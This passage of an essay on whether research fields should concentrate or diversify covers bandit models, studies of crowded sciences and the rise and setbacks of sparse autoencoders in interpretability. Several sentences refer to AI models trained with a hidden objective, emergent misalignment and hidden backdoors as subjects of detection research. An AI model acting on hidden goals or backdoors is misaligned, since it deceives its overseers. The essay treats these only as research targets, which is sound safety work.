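|---|---|
| All open the box that most clues name | 38% |
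| Each opens a different box, ignoring the clues | 50% |
| Each chooses after seeing all the clues, and those who pick the right box split the prize | 60% |
| Each follows their own clue | 83% |
| A coordinator assigns them to the eight likeliest boxes | 86% |

Pooling the clues nearly doubles the accuracy of the best single guess, but if everyone follows that guess, the other seven attempts add nothing. Searchers who compete for the prize spread out somewhat, but still open too many of the same boxes. The coordinator does best by using the pooled clues to give everyone a different box. When clues are plentiful, the best guess is almost always right, so following it together is a problem only when evidence is weak. The example leaves out critical mass, since one person is enough to open a box. In alignment, a coordinator might have to assign a whole team to each of a few agendas.

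### Which ways of keeping alternatives going are worth using?

Once a field knows which approach is best, further work on the others is mostly wasted. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, therefore compared mechanisms from earlier models for keeping alternatives going, looking for ones that don't also cause lasting disagreement or other harm.

| What keeps alternatives going | How it works in the models | Wu and O'Connor's view |
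|---|---|---|
| Less communication | Misleading results reach fewer people | Generally a bad idea, though brief isolation can help to check a result |
| Funding for exploratory work | Some people keep testing options that look worse | Recommended |
| Demographic diversity | Moderate distrust between groups slows agreement, and mixed groups conform less | Recommended, but without encouraging distrust or conformity |
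| Ignoring marginalised researchers | The group that ignores them learns more slowly and tests more options | Unjust and harmful, so the field should promote these researchers' work |
| Companies withholding results | Everyone else learns more slowly and tests more options | Companies should have to share their research |
| Stubbornness and mild confirmation bias | People keep testing ideas after bad results | Too risky to encourage, though removing them could also have a cost |

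Four Event Horizon Telescope teams worked separately, with different methods, to make images of a black hole, then compared the results. Because the teams had not influenced each other, their agreement was stronger evidence that the images were right.

Wu and O'Connor mainly recommend that funders coordinate exploration. Most money could go to the most promising theories, with smaller amounts reserved for the others. Changing direction can be expensive for a laboratory, so a funder may do better to give a few groups long-term support for less promising work than to ask every group to explore occasionally. The groups doing the less promising work are less likely to make a discovery, so fairness may require compensating them. When reviewers disagree about which projects are promising, a funder could hold a lottery that gives the favoured ones better odds.

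Long-term support is especially important if exploration harms careers. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Utopia?*, used language models to simulate researchers who submit papers, review them and apply for grants. "Explorers", who moved into distant topics, had 29.8 percent of their papers accepted, compared with 39.2 percent for "exploiters", who stayed with familiar ones. After ten years, 41 percent of the explorers and about 53 percent of the exploiters were still active. In simulations with mostly explorers, research at first covered a wide range of topics, but so many people left that diversity fell. Communities in which most people moved to nearby topics stayed more diverse over the ten years. These careers are simulated, but the results suggest that a funder who pays people to start exploratory work should also check whether those people can afford to continue it.

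Wu and O'Connor expect companies to complicate coordination, because businesses fund 72 percent of research and development in the United States. In one of Wu's models, a small group that kept its results private but read everyone else's tended to find the truth more often than the people who shared. The same could happen in alignment, since many of its researchers work at AI companies, which can keep their results private. Companies may do less research if they have to publish it all immediately, so Wu and O'Connor suggest they could share it after a set period.

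A bandit model also assumes that researchers know their options and can easily compare the results. Wu and O'Connor give the example of a drug that is worse than its rival when used alone but very effective in combination with another treatment. Doctors who correctly dropped the worse drug would miss the combination. An alignment method that fails on its own could likewise be a useful safeguard when combined with others. If many discoveries are of this kind, a field should keep more alternatives going, and for longer, than would be optimal in a bandit model.

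### How much do real laboratories explore?

The best data on how laboratories choose between exploring and committing come from the Protein Structure Initiative, a US programme that ran from 2000 to 2015 and cost $1.3 billion, in which large laboratories worked out the structures of proteins. In *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff*, Ran Zhuo analysed nearly a million of their experimental trials on more than 300,000 projects. The failure rate was 98 percent. Each protein is like a slot machine, and each trial is a play. Unlike plays on ordinary slot machines, trials on one protein also gave the laboratories information about similar proteins, and Zhuo's model allowed for this.

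Zhuo compared the laboratories' decisions with several standard rules, including the Gittins index and a "greedy" rule of always picking the project with the best expected reward. A version of UCB1 (upper confidence bound) fitted best at every laboratory. The basic rule scores each project by adding a bonus of √(2 ln N / J) to its average reward so far, where N is the total number of trials and J is the number on that project. After 100 trials, a project with 2 trials gets a bonus of 2.1, and one with 50 trials gets a bonus of 0.4. People who use the rule therefore return to projects they know little about, and explore a project less as they learn more about it. In the version that fitted best, the bonus also shrank with time, so the laboratories favoured more recent projects.

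Zhuo then simulated what would have happened under other rules. The greedy rule did worse than the alternatives at every laboratory. One large laboratory could have increased its total reward by up to 28 percent by testing options for a fixed period and then working on the best, a rule called explore-then-commit. Some other laboratories were already using the best rule Zhuo tested. Perfect information about every project's prospects would have nearly doubled the rewards.

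These figures depend on the bandit model describing the laboratories well, though their managers told Zhuo that it broadly did. The study also can't explain why explore-then-commit suited one laboratory better than others. For alignment, the most relevant finding may be that the laboratories did explore. Each laboratory's managers could see all its trials and benefited from what they learned, so they had less reason to free-ride than separate groups do. They also got clear results quickly, which made it much easier to know when to stop. An alignment funder could manage a set of small projects similarly, but would have to judge them on weaker evidence.

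### Do cheap AI experiments make exploration cheaper?

AI systems that run experiments could make many tests quicker. A three-year test might consist of two years of experiments and one year of working out what the results mean. If AI makes the experiments ten times faster, the test takes 1.2 years, and a team needs only 2.1 years remaining to benefit from it, down from 5.1. Even if the experiments were instant, the team would still need 1.7 years unless AI also helped interpret the results.

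Making many small attempts is also useful only if the attempts differ. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight of Teamwork*, had language models search for formulas that fit scientific data, with 50 calls to the model for each of 100 problems. Ten independent runs of five calls beat a single run of 50 calls on 86 problems and lost on 11. The typical improvement was small, but some were very large, and on average the error fell to about a fifth of the single run's. When five agents formed a ring and each read its neighbour's latest answer, their average error was about twice that of five independent agents.

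This does not necessarily contradict Zollman, who found that a ring did better than a fully connected network. Shi and colleagues compared their ring with agents who shared nothing, and they could not establish whether full sharing was better or worse than working independently. The ring's agents also produced fewer distinct formulas, a median of 2 per problem against 8.5 for the independent agents, but the researchers found no consistent link between the number of distinct formulas and the final score.

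The experiment differs greatly from alignment research. Its main results come from a small language model on a narrow task, and even with ten runs, the model beat a simple constant guess on only 38 of the 100 problems. A computer could score every formula automatically, but the choice of scoring rule still affected which kind of team looked best. Alignment researchers would have to decide which of many easily produced results to believe without such a clear score. They also can't assume that more agents will try more ideas, since the agents in the jailbreak experiment converged on similar methods even when they started with different ones.

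*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) suggests what can go wrong when good scores are easier to get than good theories. In 2,301 simulations, artificial scientists collected data, built theories and copied parts of each other's. They could judge a theory only by how well it fitted the data they had, and they consistently overestimated how well it described the rest of their simulated world. Preferring the theories that looked most successful made this worse. It removed poor theories efficiently, but it also narrowed the search, so the scientists missed better ones. The gap grew as the world became more complex. A field that uses AI to run a thousand experiments on the same inadequate benchmark may likewise become more confident without becoming more accurate.

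Individual researchers might also use the time they save to publish more of what they already do. FQxI's *Risky Business* reports on a study of 41 million papers, in which authors who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who didn't and advanced faster in their careers. More productive researchers may have adopted AI first, so AI may not have caused the whole difference. But the finding gives junior researchers a reason to choose projects that AI can speed up.

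Those will often be projects on established agendas, which already have benchmarks and software that AI agents can use. If AI doubled the known agenda's yield in the first example to 0.6 units a year and did nothing for the untested one, a team would need 6k years left for a test to be worthwhile, instead of 1.7k. With four years left, even the one-year test would no longer be worthwhile for a single team. A field that assigned a tenth of its researchers to the test would need only 18 months left.

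## What has concentration done to other sciences?

Five large studies of publication records from crowded topics in other sciences each found some drawback to concentration. James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, co-wrote four of them, so they are not fully independent evidence. Deliberate concentration has also produced great successes, such as the Human Genome Project.

### Crowding, ageing and exhaustion

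Suppose 100 researchers make 20 important discoveries in a field's first decade, and 1,000 researchers make another 20 in its second. Discoveries per person have fallen by 90 percent. Crowding could be the cause, if most of the newcomers repeated each other's work. But the early researchers may have made the easy discoveries and left the hard ones. Researchers may also have come to agree on the field's basic ideas as it aged, and so had less reason to replace them.

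Some decline is likely even without crowding. *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* (He and Zhang, 2009) traced three decades of discoveries about gene and protein interactions in yeast and found that researchers tended to study the important subjects earlier.

To isolate the effect of crowding, a study would have to compare two fields of the same age with similar prospects, one of which had become more concentrated for reasons unrelated to those prospects. It would also need a measure of success that the crowd can't influence. Citations are a poor measure because a larger crowd produces more of them.

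### What happens when a leading scientist dies?

The death of a leading scientist allows a nearly ideal comparison, because it suddenly changes who dominates a subfield without changing the subfield's age or using up its easy results. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and 3,076 narrow subfields they had worked in. They compared these subfields with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who had not died, adjusting for each subfield's age.

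After a death, the scientist's former co-authors published about 21 percent fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison suggested they would have. People who had never written a paper with the scientist published 8.6 percent more. The number of their papers among the most cited 1 percent rose by 38 percent, while the number in the bottom three-quarters of the citation ranking did not clearly increase. These newcomers worked on central topics, but most of the growth came from papers that cited only work from outside the subfield.

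Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep people out. They think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure in that person's own subfield. After a star died, fewer newcomers entered subfields where the star's collaborators formed a close-knit group or held positions that let them limit access to funding and journals.

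The increase appeared after sudden deaths as well as expected ones, so it is hard to attribute to ageing or exhaustion. But the study doesn't show that subfields were better off without their stars. Total output rose by an uncertain 5.2 percent, excluding the papers the stars would have written. The study also measures the influence of one dominant person, whereas a topic can be very crowded because fifty independent teams work on it, even if none of them dominates.

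### Do concentrated communities get their facts right?

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, measured success independently of the research communities' own opinions. They collected 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a human gene, then checked them against results from robots that had tested thousands of drugs on human cells. A claim counted as replicated if the robotic tests showed an effect in the same direction.

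Claims with more supporting papers matched the robots' results more often. Among claims for which the robots' experiments showed a consistent effect, those with one supporting paper typically matched 19 percent more often than chance would predict, and those with about seven matched 45.5 percent more often.

However, the benefit depended on who wrote the papers. Danchev and colleagues measured centralisation for 2,493 claims that were each supported by several papers. Centralisation was high when a few scientists had written most of the papers on a claim and many others had contributed to only one. The odds of replication for the most centralised claims were 0.36 times those for the least centralised. If a claim from the least centralised community had a 75 percent chance of replicating, a similar claim from the most centralised one would have a 52 percent chance. A claim with many papers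 from a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim with a single paper.

Repeated collaboration also made disagreement rare. Two papers on the same claim agreed on the direction of the effect 98.9 percent of the time if they had an author in common, and 88.9 percent of the time if they didn't. Communities with overlapping authors also tended to use the same methods, so a second paper from the same community could easily repeat the first one's mistake, as laboratories did when they all used contaminated cells.

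The main weakness is that cause and effect could run the other way. Outside teams that test a true claim will probably confirm it and publish, which makes its community less centralised, whereas teams that test a false claim may find no effect and not publish, leaving only the original group's papers. Danchev and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing only claims with several supporting papers and a consistent effect in the robots' data, but they couldn't remove it. Their test is also lenient, since a claim passes if the direction of the effect is right, even if the size is wrong.

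An experiment can avoid the problem of reverse causation by assigning people to networks. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists tried to improve statistical models, and varied how efficiently information travelled within each group. Groups with less efficient networks consistently found better solutions. Neither ageing nor exhaustion can explain this, because the experimenters chose the networks. The result is some evidence from real people for Zollman's idea that slower communication can preserve useful variety, at least on complex problems. But the experiment tested how well groups find solutions, and a group that does this well may still be bad at catching false results.

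### Do large fields stop changing?

Chu and Evans argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021) that a field can publish so many papers that it can't absorb new ideas. Overloaded readers judge a new paper by how it relates to famous ones, so authors tie their work to those papers and keep citing them. New ideas also arrive so quickly that they compete for attention and few gain a following.

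They tested this on 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects, from 1960 to 2014. The table gives their estimates for a small and a large field. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the work it built on.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
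| New papers that are disruptive | 49% | 13% |
| New papers among the most disruptive 5% across all fields | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Median time for a successful paper to enter the most-cited 0.1% | 9 years | under 1 year |

Few papers in large fields ever reach the top 0.1 percent, and those that do seem to become famous almost at once. This leaves little chance for an idea that needs years to win people over, so the last row is less encouraging than it may look.

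Large fields are also usually old, so age might explain the pattern. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans compare each subject with itself in other years and adjust for the calendar year. With these adjustments, a tenfold increase in papers raises the ranking correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Without them, the figures in the table imply a rise of about 0.25. Most of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from age and differences between subjects, though some of it seems real. Chu and Evans acknowledge that they can't rule out ageing directly, and they have no measure of how many easy discoveries were left.

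A field can also make progress while its most-cited papers stay the same. The most-cited paper in molecular biology, which describes a method for measuring tiny amounts of protein, has led the list since 1982, yet Chu and Evans concede that nobody would call the field stagnant. Scientists cite the paper because they use the method, and a field should want shared tools like this. Citation counts don't show whether a paper offers a useful tool or an idea that people should have abandoned.

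Yeast research, a smaller area, also provides contrary evidence. There, He and Zhang found that the set of most-studied genes and proteins changed much more than chance would predict, even though researchers preferred familiar subjects to new ones.

### Do scientists search too close to what they know?

In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues asked whether scientists could have uncovered the same knowledge with fewer experiments. They used millions of biomedical papers and patents from a 30-year period to build a network of chemicals, with each link representing a published relationship between two chemicals. Scientists mostly chose experiments close to well-studied chemicals in the network, and their choices became more conservative over time.

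The researchers then used a supercomputer to try thousands of other strategies on a sample of the network. The scientists' usual strategy was efficient at first, when almost any experiment near an important chemical was likely to find something. Once the network was mature, the usual strategy did much worse than strategies that took more risks and looked for links between distant chemicals. Publishing failed experiments also sped up discovery substantially, because fewer people repeated them.

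Every simulated strategy searched the same network, so exhaustion can't explain the differences between them. But the network contains only relationships that scientists eventually published, so it can't be used to estimate how many others remain untried. Counting links also gives a trivial relationship as much weight as one that leads to a cure. The simulations are good evidence that more efficient strategies were possible, but not of how much sooner patients would have benefited.

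UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) also describes a companion study by three of the same researchers. It found that scientists were six times as likely to do "repeat" research as to report a new link between chemicals. The ratio stayed stable for 25 years, while the number of possible new links grew enormously. Papers with new links received more citations on average, but the researchers thought the extra reward was too small to compensate for the risk.

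Some of that repetition must have been useful, since claims with several supporting papers were more reliable in Danchev and colleagues' data. But 89 percent of the claims there appeared in only one paper. Biomedicine may therefore repeat some work too often and leave much of the rest unchecked. If so, moving replication effort to neglected claims would do more good than reducing replication overall.

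The most recent of the five studies concerns AI, which could either widen scientists' search or draw them towards problems that AI handles well. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in January 2026) is the source of FQxI's figures on AI and productivity. It covers 41 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and it identified 310,957. They then mapped the papers so that those on similar topics lay close together, and measured how much of the map equal-sized samples covered.

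Samples of AI papers covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 percent less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call the groups around these AI papers "lonely crowds" because many people work near the same popular result without building on each other's work, and some probably duplicate it. The repeated demonstrations of emergent misalignment were somewhat similar.

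Data availability was the explanation that best fitted their results. Scientists used AI far more on topics with plenty of data, while a topic's popularity and funding were almost unrelated to how much they used it. A tool could plausibly concentrate a field this way without researchers copying each other.

The 4.63 percent figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole became that much narrower. AI papers were only 0.75 percent of the total, and if scientists wrote them in addition to their usual work, the total range of topics could even have grown. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data also predates large language models.

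*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tended to be more novel, both in what they studied and in how they combined ideas. This is compatible with concentration, because a hundred papers can each do something new and still all be about proteins with large public databases. A funder who judges proposals one at a time, and only on novelty, could miss this crowding completely.

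### When concentration succeeded

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, aimed to read the whole sequence of human DNA. Its leaders set the goal, divided the genome among laboratories in several countries, and chose one main method. The laboratories first mapped large overlapping pieces of DNA, then read each piece and put the results in order.

In 1996 the Human Genome Project's researchers agreed to share new sequences rapidly, under rules known as the Bermuda Principles. *Imagining the "open" university* reports that people have credited the agreement with speeding up the sequencing and leading to the discovery of new genes. Other biologists could use a stretch of DNA sequence long before the project was finished, so even partial results had value. The article also notes that no controlled study has compared the pace of public and private projects, so nobody can say how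 much of the success came from sharing.

Some scientists had proposed skipping the map, breaking the whole genome into small fragments, and using computers to reassemble them. The project's leaders thought this too risky, but a private company, Celera, adopted the method in 1998. Both groups published drafts in February 2001, though Celera had also used the public project's data. Versions of the rejected method later became standard for sequencing new genomes. The public project was right to concentrate, but biology also benefited because somebody else had the money to try the alternative.

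Sequencing the genome was unusually well suited to concentration. Everyone knew what a finished genome would look like, and anyone could check how much of it was done. The researchers stacked almost perfectly, in Soares's terms, because laboratories working on different chromosomes never duplicated each other's work and their results fitted together without further research.

Concentrating on a question can also work when nobody knows which method will answer it. Since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP have tried to predict protein shapes that other scientists have worked out but not yet published. The organisers choose the proteins, deadlines and scoring, but the teams choose their own methods. For years, teams that simulated the physics of proteins competed with teams that relied on similar known proteins or on machine learning. All could use a public archive of known structures, to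 which laboratories like those in Zhuo's study contributed. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin, and much of the field then adopted its approach.

The contest came close to transient diversity because it kept several approaches in use until one was clearly better. It worked because the scores were based on real proteins. A team couldn't do well by pleasing other teams, and a much better score left little doubt that the method was better.

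### Which findings apply to a field of a thousand people?

Independent confirmation should be valuable in alignment too, because its value doesn't depend on a field being as large as biomedicine. The claims Danchev and colleagues used to study centralisation had only two or three supporting papers each, on average. Alignment researchers often work for the same few organisations and test the same models, so five papers in favour of a method may amount to fewer than five independent checks. A funder could improve on this fairly cheaply by paying for each important result to be tested by a team that uses different methods and has no recent co-authors in common with the original team.

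Deference to leading figures could also occur in a small field. The typical subfield in Azoulay and colleagues' study had produced only about 60 papers by the time its star died, so it was probably no larger than many alignment agendas. But the renewal that followed depended on a large supply of qualified outsiders, and US medical schools alone have more than 200,000 faculty members. Alignment would have to draw its outsiders from machine learning and other fields. Azoulay and colleagues also advise against applying their results to fields with very small teams or a few huge ones. Alignment has both independent theorists and large company laboratories.

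The slowdown that Chu and Evans found depends much more on the size of the field. A thousand researchers would probably publish a few thousand papers a year at most, which is near the small end of the range they studied, where new papers still often replace the leading ones. Alignment researchers may be overloaded anyway, since many also have to follow the far larger literature on machine learning.

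Rzhetsky and colleagues' results partly support concentration in alignment. Staying close to well-studied objects was efficient while the network was new, and most experimental work on aligning language models is only a few years old. Their case for taking more risks gets stronger as an agenda matures and its obvious experiments run out. The case for publishing failures applies to fields of any size, and may be strongest in a small one, where a team that repeats a single unpublished failure can waste a large share of the agenda's total effort.

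The 4.63 percent figure for AI papers shouldn't be applied to alignment, because Hao and colleagues left out computer science. But plentiful data probably attracts alignment researchers too. Researchers can study jailbreaks with public models and thousands of ready-made prompts, but they have no comparable data on superintelligence. This difference in data will probably matter more if AI agents do more of the research.

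The Human Genome Project is a good model for alignment work that people can divide into known pieces, such as building a large, shared set of deliberately misaligned models for testing detectors. A contest like CASP would suit questions where the organisers know the right answer and the teams don't, such as which of several models has a hidden backdoor. Neither would settle which methods will work on superintelligence, because nobody can yet list the pieces of that problem or check an answer to it.

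## What happened when interpretability researchers converged on sparse autoencoders?

After encouraging results in 2023, many alignment researchers who reverse-engineer neural networks quickly took up one tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In March 2025 Google DeepMind gave SAEs lower priority because a simpler method had beaten them on a practical task. By late 2026 several teams were disputing whether the problem SAEs were meant to solve had existed in the form people assumed.

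### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

A language model passes text through a series of layers, and much of each layer's computation happens in thousands of neurons. A neuron is a number that the model recalculates for every token (a word or part of a word). The simplest way to study a neuron is to collect the inputs that make it large and look for what they have in common.

Researchers often found nothing in common among the inputs that activated a given neuron. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others described a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic because they seem to have several unrelated meanings. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept with a combination of neurons and uses every neuron in many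 combinations.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simple example of superposition. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons have only three pairs, so the network gains nothing, but a hundred neurons have 4,950 pairs. However, the pairs can interfere with each other. If a text mentions a cat and a chair, all three neurons fire, just as they would if it also mentioned bread. Superposition therefore works best when most concepts are absent most of the time, which is true of ordinary text.

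In a network like this, someone who looks only at neuron 1 sees a mixture of cats and chairs. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the individual neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding" and that researchers first had to find better components.

The evidence at the time was more mixed than this suggests. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used one language model to explain the neurons of another, GPT-2 XL, and even by its most generous measure could interpret only about 1.7 percent of them. But other researchers who searched language models in 2023 found clear examples of both superposition and neurons with a single meaning. In 2022, Anthropic had raised the share of neurons that a person could quickly explain from 35 to 60 percent by changing one mathematical function inside a model, though the change may have made other concepts harder to find. How many neurons researchers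 could explain evidently depended on the model's design, and perhaps also on the quality of their tools.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another neural network. At a given point in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the activity for one token is a list of 4,096 numbers. A typical SAE converts this list into 32,768 features. Only a few dozen of them are above zero for any one token, and the SAE uses those to rebuild the original list.

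If x is the original list, the features are f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where W is a table of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A second table of weights, D, rebuilds the list as x̂ = Df + b. In the early versions, training minimised

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the error in the rebuilt list, and the second is a penalty for using features. If the activity contains an amount r of a single feature, the sum of the two terms is smallest when the recorded value is r − λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With λ at 1, a weak signal of 0.4 is recorded as 0 and a strong signal of 3 as 2.5. Later designs reduced this distortion of strong signals.

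Researchers then read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and label it, or have a language model do so. They can also raise or lower a feature's activation and watch how the output of the model being studied changes. The training formula has no term for meaning, but people hoped that the few features needed to rebuild the model's activity would be the concepts it was using.

### The rush of 2023 and 2024

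The early results explain why so many researchers joined. Anthropic's 2023 paper studied a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. A person scored samples of neurons and SAE features on a scale up to 14, according to how well an explanation fitted them. The median neuron scored 0, because the rater could form no hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. Some features responded to Arabic script, others to DNA sequences. A few weeks earlier, a separate group led by Hoagy Cunningham had reported similar success in small open models. The two teams had reached the same conclusion from different models, which was evidence that SAEs were worth trying.

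Larger companies soon showed that the method could scale. In May 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers fixed it at a high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. In June OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Goodfire, an interpretability company that later led the challenge to SAEs, trained one on Llama-3-8B and promoted the idea of controlling models through the SAE's features. According to Astral Codex Ten, tens of millions of dollars went into the field.

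Researchers working on SAEs also built tools that anyone could use. In July 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total. Training them took about 15 percent as much computing power as training the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, far more than most university groups could afford. Llama Scope, from a group in China, added 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. The website Neuronpedia let anyone search these features, read the passages that activated them and test what happened when they were changed, so a student could start a project in an afternoon without training anything.

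In March 2024 Samuel Marks and colleagues published a method, with code and a benchmark, for finding circuits, the small sets of components that produce a particular behaviour. Circuits made of SAE features were far smaller than circuits made of neurons. This seemed to confirm that SAE features were better units than neurons, and later projects reused the comparison.

By late 2024, people were proposing new kinds of SAE faster than anyone could compare them. Most papers reported how accurately an SAE rebuilt a model's internal activity with a given number of features. SAEBench, a benchmark first released that December, used eight measures, some based on practical tasks, and included more than 200 SAEs of different designs. It showed that better scores on the usual measures did not reliably mean better performance on practical tasks. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, did slightly worse on the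 usual measures but substantially better at separating concepts from each other. Some of the work on new designs had therefore improved scores that mattered less than people thought, and it took a shared benchmark to show this.

### The setbacks of 2025

In January 2025, researchers reported a test that would have been useful much earlier. They trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had therefore learned nothing, at sizes from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. A language model then labelled each feature and tried to predict from the label which texts would activate it. On average, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones.

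One explanation is that text already has the kind of structure that SAEs are designed to extract. The word "Tuesday" is either present or absent, and a random network may preserve enough of that difference for an SAE to recover it. In a revised version a year later, the researchers concluded that some features of trained models clearly come from what the model has learned, but that the usual average scores often can't show whether a given SAE has found them. Papers that had relied on those scores alone were therefore weaker than they looked. Their claims about particular features could still have been right, especially if changing the feature had changed the model's behaviour in the way its label implied.

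The features also depended on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random initialization. In one case, with about 131,000 features per SAE, only 30 percent appeared in both runs. If SAEs recovered a fixed list of the model's concepts, two runs should agree much more. Both sets of features could still be useful descriptions of the model, just as a bus map and a park map of the same city can both be useful.

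The result that changed the most minds came from Google DeepMind in March 2025. Its interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope, tested whether SAEs helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts, a task that a safety team might actually have to do. The detector also had to work on kinds of prompt missing from its training data. The team compared SAEs with linear probes, a much older technique. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples, and classifies the prompt as harmful if the sum is high enough.

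The probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used one SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One that combined about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes fitted to the SAE's reconstruction of the activity did worse than probes fitted to the original activity, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost some of the information needed to recognise harm.

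The team announced that it would give fundamental SAE research lower priority. It kept SAEs as one tool among others, since they had helped it notice faults in its datasets, but it suspected that the field had invested too much in them. Two other comparisons added to the evidence from the team's single task. Another group, which included some of the same people, had tried SAEs on 113 classification datasets under conditions meant to favour them, such as very few examples or many wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage over ordinary methods. AxBench found that simple methods also beat SAEs at steering a model's behaviour.

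### What SAEs may still be good for

In all of these comparisons, the researchers already knew what they were looking for. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in June 2025 that SAEs are the wrong tool for finding known concepts. A probe for harmful intent needs labelled examples, so nobody can fit a probe for a concept they haven't thought of. An SAE learns thousands of features from unlabelled data, and a researcher can then check which are unusually active in the cases of interest. Someone with a collection of headlines, for instance, can look for the features that distinguish the ones people click on.

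Alignment researchers have used SAEs in this way. For example, they found persona features in models with emergent misalignment without having to guess in advance that a persona was involved. In an experiment Anthropic reported in March 2025, four teams tried to discover the hidden objective of a model that had been trained to have one. Three teams succeeded. They used SAEs, but also searched the training data and questioned the model.

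This is a fairly good defence against the DeepMind result, but it is harder to test. A list of suggestive features has no obvious score comparable to a detector's error rate, and people may remember the useful suggestions and forget the others. The right test would compare sparse autoencoders with other ways of searching for the unknown, including having a language model read the data and looking at neurons, which also need no labels and which most researchers had stopped considering.

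### Did neurons need untangling?

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) re-examined the claim that SAE features make much smaller circuits than neurons do. The paper found that earlier comparisons had measured neurons at an unfavourable point in the model. Its two lead researchers had also led AxBench, and most of the team worked at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory.

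Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, whose activations are then combined into 4,096 outputs by a step called the down projection. Earlier comparisons had used these outputs to represent the neurons, but every output is a mixture of all 14,336. Suppose neuron A fires for plural nouns, neuron B fires for French text, and the projection produces two outputs, A + B and A − B. Both outputs change when a noun is plural or the text is French. Preserving the information about plurals therefore requires keeping both outputs, even though neuron A alone carried all of it.

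The team used the benchmark from Marks and colleagues, in which a model has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, it should choose "have" and ignore the second noun. For each of four sentence types, the team used 300 pairs of sentences to find the most important units, which form the circuit, and another 40 pairs to test them. They replaced the activity of each unit outside the circuit with that unit's average and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. If the whole model scores the right verb 5 points above the wrong one, a model with every unit averaged out scores it 1 point above, and the circuit scores it 4.8 points above, the circuit is 95 percent faithful. A good circuit must also be complete, meaning that the preference disappears when the circuit is removed.

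Circuits made from neurons were about 100 times smaller than those made from the projection's outputs. This removed most of the apparent advantage of SAEs. The rest disappeared when the team changed how it estimated each neuron's importance. The usual method, integrated gradients, takes two versions of a sentence and averages the neuron's estimated effect at several points between them. It required ten passes through the model here and can be inaccurate. The team's method, RelP, holds the model's nonlinear parts fixed at their values for one sentence, so it needs only one pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and the circuits were as small as those made of SAE features. The neurons kept their advantage over the projection's outputs when the team gave the method only one version of each sentence, and the team found further support in two Gemma models.

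Subject-verb agreement is a simple behaviour, so the researchers also asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They identified 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially clear descriptions. These formed six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups Anthropic had found in a different model with a more elaborate relative of the SAE. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, Llama named the capital of a different state. Across 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron usually made Llama answer with the state instead of its capital.

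This is strong evidence that the old comparison was unfair, but weaker evidence that neurons make a model easy to understand. The researchers say that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret, and in one test they needed about 100,000 connections to preserve 80 percent of a simple grammatical behaviour.

### Cammarata's essay and the replies

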